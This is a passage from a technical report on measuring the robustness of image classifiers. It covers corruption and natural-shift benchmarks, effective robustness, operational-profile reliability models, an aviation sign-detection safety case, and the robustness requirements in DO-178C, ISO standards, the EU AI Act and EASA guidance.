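| Perturbation | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINO v2 ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
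| Frosted glass | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Frost did more damage on Food101, a set of food photographs, where it lowered the DINO v2 classifier's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%. (The paper's text gives this drop as 3.3 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

Perturbations that spread the embeddings more also tended to reduce accuracy more. Across the nine types, the correlation between the mean radius and the drop in accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the dataset and classifier. The correlations for smallest cosine similarity differed from these by at most 0.01. The two metrics agree closely because the radius of the smallest enclosing ball is always between 0.5 and about 0.71 times the largest distance between two embeddings, and that distance determines the smallest cosine similarity. The fourth property is reasonable to require, but in the team's experiments embeddings never scattered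 widely enough for it to matter, so the choice between the metrics made little practical difference.

The third property has a more serious drawback, because a model that gives every image the same embedding would get a perfect score of 0. Fine-tuning CLIP only to keep embeddings stable under JPEG compression reduced the mean radius to 0.01 and accuracy to 0.16%, close to guessing among 1,000 classes. Adding a second training goal, to keep embeddings near their original values, gave a radius of 0.06 and an accuracy of 67.99%. Anyone who reports an embedding metric should therefore report accuracy with it.

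### When training resembles the test

Developers often train models on altered copies of images, a practice called data augmentation. Leaving the 15 benchmark corruptions out of training is meant to keep the test fair, but other augmentations can resemble them. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces an effect much like motion blur.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance in three steps:

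1. Apply an alteration to 100 images and average the change it makes to their embeddings in an ordinary classifier. The result is a list of numbers, f, that represents the alteration.
2. Average f over 100 random samples of the test corruption.
3. Draw 100,000 augmentations from the training scheme and find the one whose f is closest to that average in L2 distance.

They call this smallest distance the minimal sample distance. With a for an augmentation and c for a corruption, it is

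MSD = minₐ ||f(a) − mean f(c)||.

The minimum suits the problem because a network can learn from rare examples. When a network was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its errors on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. The distance between the averages of the two distributions (a simple form of the MMD used to compare datasets) grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the errors poorly.

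The team then trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. The rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6 on 12 of the 15 corruptions (brightness was one of the exceptions), so networks generally did better when some of their training images resembled the corrupted test images.

If part of the gain on a benchmark comes from augmentations that resemble its corruptions, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and selected ten that were far from those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted these ten so that a ResNet-50 with default training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives error rates.

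| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

AugMix, which blends chains of ordinary image edits, lowered error on ImageNet-C by 8.9 points compared with default training. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lowered it by 8.8. On the new corruptions, AugMix lowered error by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by only 1.1. DeepAugment with AugMix also lost much of its advantage on the new corruptions, but it had the lowest error on both sets, so some of its improvement was not specific to ImageNet-C.

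Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error, which makes it unlikely that the new corruptions are simply harder. But ten corruptions are a small sample, and without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been within 0.2 points of default training. The team argues that a set of corruptions needs its own held-out test set, as a set of images does. An mCE is much more informative when developers also report which augmentations they used.

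### The rebuilt test sets

Simulated corruptions alter an existing photograph. In a natural shift, the images are unaltered but come from a different source or selection process, so there is no perturbation to measure or limit.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make the natural shift as small as possible by repeating the original procedures for building the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the same parent collection and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr, choosing uploads from a similar period, and copied the original labelling instructions.

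Accuracy fell for every model, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain falls this large, because the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most one point.

The obvious suspicion was that a decade of tuning on the same test images had inflated the old scores. If so, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Straight lines fitted the results well:

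- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, model accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet. Details of how people select images can therefore change accuracy by more than ten points, even when everyone follows the same instructions. Dataset builders rarely control these details, so a single accuracy figure poorly predicts accuracy on images from a new source.

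### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) turned this regular pattern into a metric in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Ranking models by their accuracy on shifted data mixes robustness with general accuracy. For example, if one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another's falls from 90% to 76%, the second model ranks higher even though it loses 14 points instead of 5.

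Ranking by the size of the fall doesn't separate them either. On the ImageNet line above, a model with 60% accuracy on the old images should lose 13.6 points and one with 80% should lose 11.4, though neither has any special resistance to the shift. Effective robustness instead compares a model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the trend fitted to models without robustness training. The line predicts 68.6% for a model with 80% on the old images. If the model scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. Taori and colleagues fit their trend on a transformed scale, so their figures differ slightly from a straight-line calculation.

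A method can raise effective robustness (ρ) while making a model worse on both test sets, because a large drop in ordinary accuracy also lowers the predicted shifted accuracy. Effective robustness is therefore reported with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. On a test that picks the worst of several nearly identical video frames, models trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them had a relative robustness of −8.5 points.

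Measuring how far a model departs from the trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data also requires that such a trend exist. On ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, no single line fits all models. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while above that level each additional percentage point of ordinary accuracy comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy.

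Effective robustness is best for judging whether a training method helps. An engineer choosing a model for shifted conditions should still pick one that scores 76% on data from those conditions over one that scores 75%, even if its effective robustness is lower.

### Do corruption scores predict natural shift?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Among models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet set, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation there. For effective robustness to Lp attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

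mCE and accuracy on the rebuilt set of new photographs tend to improve together, because both improve with ordinary accuracy. But once an engineer knows a model's ordinary accuracy, its mCE adds little information about how well it will do on the rebuilt set.

Training on far more data helped most, though not reliably. One model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on natural dataset shift, but another trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points.

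The result depends on the kind of shift. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment with AugMix, which trains on synthetic alterations, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this dataset. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and also had a relative robustness of 5.7, so it improved accuracy on ImageNet-R. These are large exceptions to the general pattern, and a developer whose system will see drawings or signs in unusual styles has good reason to consider such methods.

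Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance could explain the difference, because robustness to a synthetic corruption should transfer only to natural images that look similar to the corrupted ones. They did not test this on natural images. Taori and colleagues found that some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated better with dataset shifts than others, but training on those two did not give models substantial effective robustness.

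*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. It identifies three factors to consider when choosing corruptions: the number of categories, the balance among them, and the total number of corruptions. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four of blur but only one of compression, so its mean gives noise three times the weight of compression, whether or not the cameras being used are noisy.

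## From metric to safety evidence

A safety assessor needs an upper bound on how often a system fails dangerously, per hour of operation or per demand (an occasion on which the system has to act). The bound applies within a stated operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example from civil aviation, where guidance allows an average probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour for a failure that would only slightly reduce an aircraft's safety margins or slightly increase the crew's workload. The permitted probability is lower for failures with worse consequences.

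A robustness score can contribute to such a bound, but it supplies only part of the calculation. Suppose a car's camera has to detect 20 pedestrians an hour. Glare affects 2% of these encounters, and in glare the camera misses the pedestrian 5% of the time. One miss in ten happens when the car is on course to hit the pedestrian, and a radar catches 99% of those cases. Glare then causes

20 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

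dangerous failures per hour. A corruption test with realistic glare could provide the 5%. The other numbers have to come from traffic counts, weather records, an analysis of the hazards and tests of the radar, and the engineer has to repeat the calculation for rain, fog, dirt and every other condition that matters.

Robust accuracy under attack can't be used in this calculation because it doesn't measure how often harmful perturbations occur. For deliberate attacks, the assessor would have to estimate how often people will attempt them, and testing the model can't reveal that.

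### Dangerous errors and what the system catches

Most robustness metrics count all errors equally. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses traffic lights to show why this is a problem. Labelling a red light green is dangerous, while labelling a green light red is only a nuisance. Two classifiers could each be wrong on 1% of foggy images, even if almost all of the first classifier's errors were dangerous and almost none of the second's were.

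To find out which errors matter, Dong and colleagues studied a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. They began with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through each data flow in a system and ask what would happen if the data were late, missing or wrong. Mislabeling an object could make the vehicle navigate erratically, come too close to a pipeline or hit it. The team then drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that could cause such an accident.

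A fault tree also shows which failures the rest of the system catches. If an accident requires both the camera and the radar to fail, the engineer can multiply their failure probabilities only if the two fail independently, which they often don't. If the radar's catch rate in the pedestrian example falls from 99% to 90% in the same conditions that make the camera fail, the rate of dangerous failures rises tenfold, although the camera's robustness hasn't changed.

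Engineers can also work down the tree from a tolerable accident rate to a requirement for the classifier, but someone still has to decide what rate is tolerable. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the underwater vehicle with the human divers and remote operators it would replace, but they note that records of how well people do this job may be lacking.

### The reliability model

Dong and colleagues define a classifier's unreliability as the probability that it misclassifies the next input it receives in operation. This depends on the operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in actual use. Their model divides the input space into small regions called cells, estimates the failure rate λᵢ within each cell i, and weights it by the probability Opᵢ that an input falls in that cell:

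λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

The λᵢ come from robustness tests and the Opᵢ from data on how people use the system. For example, suppose there are only three cells:

| Cell | Share of inputs | Failure rate in the cell | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.07 × 10⁻³ |
| Less common | 0.25 | 10⁻³ | 0.25 × 10⁻³ |
| Rare | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻² | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |
| All | 1.00 | | 1.32 × 10⁻³ |

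The rare cell receives one input in 20 but accounts for about three quarters of the failures. Halving its failure rate would prevent seven times as many failures as eliminating all failures in the common cell.

An unweighted average of the three failure rates would be 7.0 × 10⁻³, more than five times the correct total, because it treats the rare cell as if it received a third of the inputs. A small random test could instead underestimate the total. Of 1,000 test inputs drawn according to the profile, only about 50 would fall in the rare cell, and there is a 36% chance that none would fail. An engineer who then took that cell's failure rate to be zero would underestimate the total by a factor of four. It is better to test the rare cell much more heavily than its share of inputs suggests, then weight each cell's failure rate by its actual share.

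The total also depends on the profile staying the same. If the rare cell's share triples to 0.15 in winter and the common cell's share falls by the same amount, the failure rate rises to 3.31 × 10⁻³ even though the model is unchanged. The engineer could instead exclude the rare cell from the operational design domain. The failure rate on the remaining inputs would be 0.34 × 10⁻³, but the system would have to detect when it had left its domain, and detection based on runtime scores misses some inputs that should be rejected.

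### How to justify the cells

In Dong's model, all inputs in a cell must have the same true label, so the cells must be small. The team relies on earlier work which found that, in several image datasets, images with different labels are at least 2r apart, where r is normally three to seven times the radius of the norm balls used in robustness studies. A cell with a radius below r should therefore contain images with only one true label.

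For CIFAR-10, Dong's team took r to be 0.106 in L∞ and chose a radius of 0.1. But the distance between images in a dataset is poor evidence about other images that could exist. The images that Sharif and colleagues altered by up to 0.1 to fool people lie inside Dong's cells. This matters less here than for robust accuracy, because the failure rate in a cell is an average, and an image drawn at random from the cell is very unlikely to be one that fools people.

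The true label of a cell without labelled data is unknown, so Dong and colleagues run the classifier on random inputs from the cell and take its most common answer as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, its estimated failure rate there is zero. The method assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, but that assumption is most doubtful in regions without data. When a cell contains data with different labels, the team cautiously sets its failure rate to 1.

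They demonstrated the method on points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The estimated misclassification probability was 0.49%, while the error on test data was 1.80%. If the test data follow the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity and should be close. The voting rule could have hidden some errors. The smooth curve the team fitted to the profile could also have lowered the estimate, because it spreads probability over a wide area and so gives less weight to a crowded region near the boundary between the classes.

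The stated uncertainty also needs checking. The paper gives a variance of 0.000004 for this estimate and an upper confidence bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Putting that variance into the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88%, so the figure listed as a variance is probably a standard deviation. Both bounds are well below the test error, so neither accounts for the main sources of uncertainty.

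An engineer could define cells by visibility, time of day and road type rather than as norm balls, which would make them much easier to match with weather and traffic records. But a cell such as "fog with visibility below 100 metres" contains many different scenes, so estimating its failure rate requires a varied sample of real or simulated foggy images, not just many perturbations of one image.

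### How to justify the profile

Dong and colleagues estimate the profile from collected data points, in the same way that the likelihood-based surprise score estimates a density from activations. This assumes that the collected data have the same proportions as the data the system will meet in use. They acknowledge that this is often false, because developers usually collect training data with similar numbers of examples for each class. A car that meets 50 parking signs for every stop sign has a different profile from a dataset with equal numbers of both. The engineer therefore needs separate data recorded in operation, though the images don't need labels.

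Images make both halves of the method harder. Cutting each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into only five ranges would produce about 10²¹⁴⁷ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a short list of features (16 numbers for CIFAR-10), estimate the profile from those, and test only a random selection of norm balls around images that resemble the collected ones. Their estimate is the weighted average

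λ ≈ (w₁λ₁ + … + wₖλₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where k is the number of balls tested and wᵢ is the estimated profile at ball i. For small failure rates within a ball, they use the multilevel splitting method of Webb and colleagues. A formal proof could also show that part of a ball contains no errors.

This makes the calculation possible, but it changes what the result covers. The balls surround only images like those already collected, so a new kind of scene gets no weight. The stated uncertainty covers the random choice of balls but treats errors in the profile and the failure rates as negligible. On MNIST, the weights were so uneven that a few balls could sway the estimate, and its variance fluctuated as the team added more balls. For the underwater vehicle, the team also removed every image with more than one kind of object to avoid deciding which label counted, although a real vehicle will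 often see a pipe and an oil barrel together.

The method also assumes that all inputs in a ball are equally likely, although real disturbances rarely resemble uniform noise. The formula works with any distribution inside the cell, so an engineer could replace the uniform distribution with one estimated from measured sensor noise.

Even with these weaknesses, the model can show a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy that a robustness score leaves out. Training on adversarial examples lowered the estimated misclassification probability on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and for the underwater vehicle. But for a wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same training reduced the detector's mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for object detectors) from 0.98 to just under 0.81. Dong and colleagues took the results as a warning that such training can make a system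 less reliable overall if it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

### An applied case: warning pilots about no-entry signs

The model gives a misclassification probability for each input. For a camera that produces ten images a second, a probability of 1.32 × 10⁻³ means about 48 wrong answers an hour. Most systems therefore combine several images before they act, and whether this helps depends on whether the errors occur together.

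Pai works through a case of this kind, adapted from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues. A neural network classifies images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs. If it detects a sign in enough of 12 consecutive images, the system warns the crew. The pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, so the warning is an extra layer of protection. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing warning as a minor failure and allows a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

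The fault tree in the original study allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He then asks how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. If each image has the same miss probability m and misses are independent, the number of misses among 12 images follows a binomial distribution. When the system requires at least six detections, it fails if seven or more images are misses:

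P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ(1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai requires 0.1, which brings the failure probability down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The whole chain of requirements is:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Warning system | Malfunctions with a probability of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour |
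| Sign detection as a whole | Fails to confirm a sign with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation |
| Decision rule | Confirms a sign after at least 6 detections in 12 images |
| Network, true miss rate | At most 0.124 per image |
| Network, miss rate in testing | At most 0.1 per image |

The decision rule allows a fairly ordinary network, one that misses one image in ten, to meet the assessor's much stricter limit on the failure rate. But the failure probability is sensitive to the miss rate and the number of detections required. The 2024 study allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections, which by the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

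Pai also calculates how many test images are needed. He allows the measured miss rate to differ from the true rate by up to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any data distribution, he needs 26,393 independent images to keep the probability of a larger difference to at most one in 1,000.

### Why errors in successive frames matter

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the network's errors on successive images are independent. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction, and braking takes another 20 metres. The system must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away, so it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect 12 images. Images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so if low sun makes the network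 miss the sign in one, it will probably miss it in the next.

Suppose glare hides the sign from the network in all 12 images on 1% of approaches, and the network misses 9.1% of images independently on the other approaches. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the network passes the test on single images. But the system fails on at least 1% of approaches, which is 50 times the limit. If the misses were perfectly correlated on every approach, the system would fail on 10% of approaches, which is 500 times the limit.

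Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but replies that the binomial model only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. His claim that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction" holds only under the model's assumption that misses are independent. In the glare example, the system meets the requirement on single images but violates the one on missed signs. The reply is therefore acceptable only if engineers test the system's failures per sign directly instead of inferring them from the miss rate per image.

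Testing per sign avoids the assumption about frames. By the 3/n bound, about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability of missing a sign, with 95% confidence. The approaches would have to cover the airports, weather and light that the aircraft will meet, in the right proportions, because repeated approaches to the same sign in the same conditions would provide very little evidence for that limit.

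One of Pai's other requirements is probably too strict. It limits the share of missed images in any set of 12 to 0.187 (the average plus one standard deviation), which allows only two misses, although the system still works with six. A network with an independent 10% chance of missing each image would exceed this limit on about 11% of approaches.

The case assumes a working camera, no objects that look like the sign and no tampering with the images. It also leaves out false alarms. Pai derives requirements for a network but doesn't test one, so the case shows how to connect a safety target with a model metric, but not that any network meets the target.

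### Robustness failures as gaps in the operating domain

Pai argues that a model fails on a perturbed or abnormal input because the operational design domain, and how often each input occurs in it, were inadequately defined. None of his requirements mentions a norm ball or a perturbation budget. Engineers already explain failures in ordinary airborne software the same way. If a program crashes on an impossible sensor reading, they conclude that nobody specified how it should handle such a reading.

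On this view, abnormal inputs belong in the domain together with normal ones, and the total error splits into two parts:

R = R⁽ʳ⁾ + R⁽ᵍ⁾.

R⁽ʳ⁾ is the share of inputs on which the model fails for lack of robustness, and R⁽ᵍ⁾ covers its other failures on inputs it hasn't seen before. Suppose a dirty lens blurs 4% of sign images, and the network misses half of those and 8.3% of the rest. Then R⁽ʳ⁾ is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, R⁽ᵍ⁾ is about 0.08, and the total just meets the limit of 0.1. Pai proposes the split but gives no values for it and leaves the choice of metrics to later work.

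The split is useful in practice because it combines robustness and ordinary accuracy in one sum. A developer who halves the errors on blurred images but raises the error rate on other images by two percentage points can make the system worse overall, and the sum shows this. The split also requires a frequency for each kind of abnormal input, which most robustness scores leave out.

The argument goes too far as a diagnosis, though. An engineer can state clearly that the domain includes slight sensor noise, and the network may still fail on it, in which case the fault is in the network rather than the definition. A complete definition of the domain may also be impossible for a camera, because nobody can list all its abnormal inputs. The boundary between the two parts is also conventional, since a dim photograph could count as either abnormal or merely unfamiliar. Where the boundary falls doesn't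 affect the total, but two teams' values of R⁽ʳ⁾ are comparable only if they use the same list of abnormal conditions.

Deliberate attacks don't fit the split well either. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly, so how often it came up in the past is a poor guide to how often it will come up in the future. For attacks, an assessor still needs a worst-case metric or a safeguard such as preventing outsiders from altering the images.

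### What standards and laws require

The main documents that set the rules mostly leave developers to decide which metric to use and what score is good enough.

DO-178C defines robustness as correct operation despite abnormal inputs and conditions. It requires tests with such inputs, for example values outside the permitted range, but specifies no robustness score or threshold. Pai explains that this is intentional. The software guidelines avoid failure probabilities and instead require a more rigorous development process when the consequences of an error are worse. That approach suits programs in which people can trace each requirement to lines of code. But a flawless process can still produce a neural network with a 10% miss rate, so Pai expects aviation to require failure-rate targets for learned components as well.

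Two international documents specifically address neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. It lists performance metrics as examples but does not prescribe one or set a pass mark. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. It covers properties such as stability, which resembles local robustness, and leaves the user to choose the input region where a property should hold. A developer could therefore follow the standard but choose a region so small that the proof has no practical value.

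Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should guard against where appropriate. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics they used. The article sets no metric or threshold for robustness, but the European Commission is to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed to write more detailed standards, including a draft on accuracy and robustness numbered prEN 18229-2.

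According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is translating the Act's requirements into aviation rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would first serve the areas of aviation that the Act identifies and could later extend to others. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency published the proposal in November 2025, closed comments in March 2026, and has not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt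 the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

Until then, developers can consult EASA's concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. EASA issued the second in 2024, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Pai notes that this paper proposes to relate safety objectives to model metrics but doesn't explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety objective, which metrics to select or what values are acceptable. He tries to fill that gap in his case study. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

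The most specific document may turn out to be ED-324, also called ARP6983, which a joint committee of the European standards organisation EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE has been preparing since 2019. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comment on the draft in August 2025. The committee's presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due by 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases due by June 2027.

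The consultation draft's title begins "Process Standard", which suggests that it will focus more on how to develop and check a model than on what score the model must reach. If so, a developer who wants to use a robustness metric as evidence will still have to justify the perturbations, the budget and the acceptable failure rate for their system, and persuade the assessor that these match the conditions the aircraft will meet in service.
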